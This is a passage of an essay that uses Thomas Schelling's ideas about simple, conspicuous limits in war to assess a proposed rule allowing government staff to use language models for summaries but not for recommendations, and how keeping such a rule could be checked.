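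The difficulty of checking compliance matters less here than it would for a limit on weapons. A state that secretly keeps extra missiles gains an advantage over its rival, but one that lets its president read slanted summaries mainly deceives itself, so it has a reason to keep a good rule whether or not anyone else does. Its rival would benefit too, since a false alarm in one capital endangers both. The main temptation to break the rule is speed. A government that believes the other side gets machine advice in seconds may decide that its own staff is too slow, and neither government would be able to see that the other was keeping the rule.

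### The case for a simple line

The best defense of an imperfect rule comes from Schelling's work on limits in war, which tries to explain why otherwise merciless armies still observed certain restraints, often without a treaty. In the chapter that Isegoria quotes, he compares "no gas" with "some gas". If armies may use some gas, they have to settle how much, where and against whom, and no two sides will settle on the same answers. "No gas" raises none of those questions. Likewise, once a commander may use ten nuclear weapons, nobody can explain why he may not use eleven. Schelling gives "Everybody knows the difference" as his only reason for treating a small nuclear bomb differently from an equal weight of ordinary explosive.

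On this account a limit has to be conspicuous enough for each side to expect the other to stop there, but it doesn't have to fall in the most logical place. During the Korean War the United States did not bomb airbases in China. The unstated rules required Chinese bombing sorties to originate in North Korea, so aircraft from Manchuria touched their wheels down on North Korean airstrips on the way to their targets. This made almost no military sense, but it kept a boundary that both sides recognized.

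A supporter of the functional line can argue in the same way that "no recommendations" is a rule an officer can remember and a colleague can enforce. This holds even though some summaries influence a commander more than some recommendations do, just as some conventional bombs do more damage than a small nuclear one. "Recommendations when the stakes are low, the evidence is good and a general approves" would start an argument each time someone used it. *An Astonishing Sixty Years* mentions that people argued a first small use of nuclear weapons would not stay small by comparing it to one little drink for a recovering alcoholic.

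The comparison with "no gas" fails because people don't all know the difference between informing and recommending, as the sentence about a proportionate response shows, and because the functional line isn't all-or-none. A rule of "no language model text" would be all-or-none, and so closer to "no gas", but it would also forbid the translations and summaries that the functional line is meant to permit. Most people who want the functional line want it because they think the stricter rule would forbid too much.

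The more serious objection is that outsiders cannot see whether a staff is keeping to the line between summary and recommendation. Schelling thought that restraints in war come about mostly through deeds, since enemies have little chance to negotiate. Each side has to show what it proposes by what it does, and the pattern has to be simple enough for the other to read. An enemy can easily see gas used on a battlefield or a bomb dropped north of the Yalu River, but it cannot see that a staff has refrained from asking a model for advice.

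Schelling did allow for a promise that only one side makes. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), he imagines two parachutists who may have to find each other after a jump. One remarks beforehand that he would head for the highest hill in sight. If they do have to jump, the other will probably go there, even if he thought the idea stupid, because it is the only proposal either has heard. A government could announce the functional line in the same way and hope that others adopted it because no one had proposed another. But the parachutists find out at the top of the hill whether the remark worked, whereas two governments that adopted the line would each have only the other's word that it was being kept.

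Detailed rules have sometimes survived. Schelling writes that countries kept to the Geneva conventions on prisoners to a remarkable extent in the Second World War, although the terms were complicated. Officials had worked out the terms in advance, and each side could make its treatment of prisoners depend on how the enemy treated the prisoners it held. Officials could also prepare a rule that allows search and summary but forbids recommendation, but a state that suspected a breach would have nothing comparable to withhold.

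The objection is much weaker inside a single headquarters, where the officer's requests are logged, her colleagues can see her screen, and a commander can ask who wrote a sentence. Schelling based part of his case for bright lines on the theory of training and self-discipline, in which the person following a rule may also be the one checking that it is kept. A government could therefore use the functional line to govern its own staff even if rivals never reached an understanding about it.

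Between states, spending may be the nearest thing to a visible sign that a rule is being kept. Schelling points out that in the 1960s Soviet officials denied that a war in Europe could stay non-nuclear, while their government spent heavily on aircraft that could deliver conventional bombs. That spending would have been useless in a war that was bound to become nuclear, so he read it as a tacit admission that such a war might not. A government could likewise pay for enough linguists and analysts to brief a president without a model, and have them practice doing so. Budgets, job notices and exercises would give a rival some evidence that the government could manage without machine advice, though not that it would choose to.
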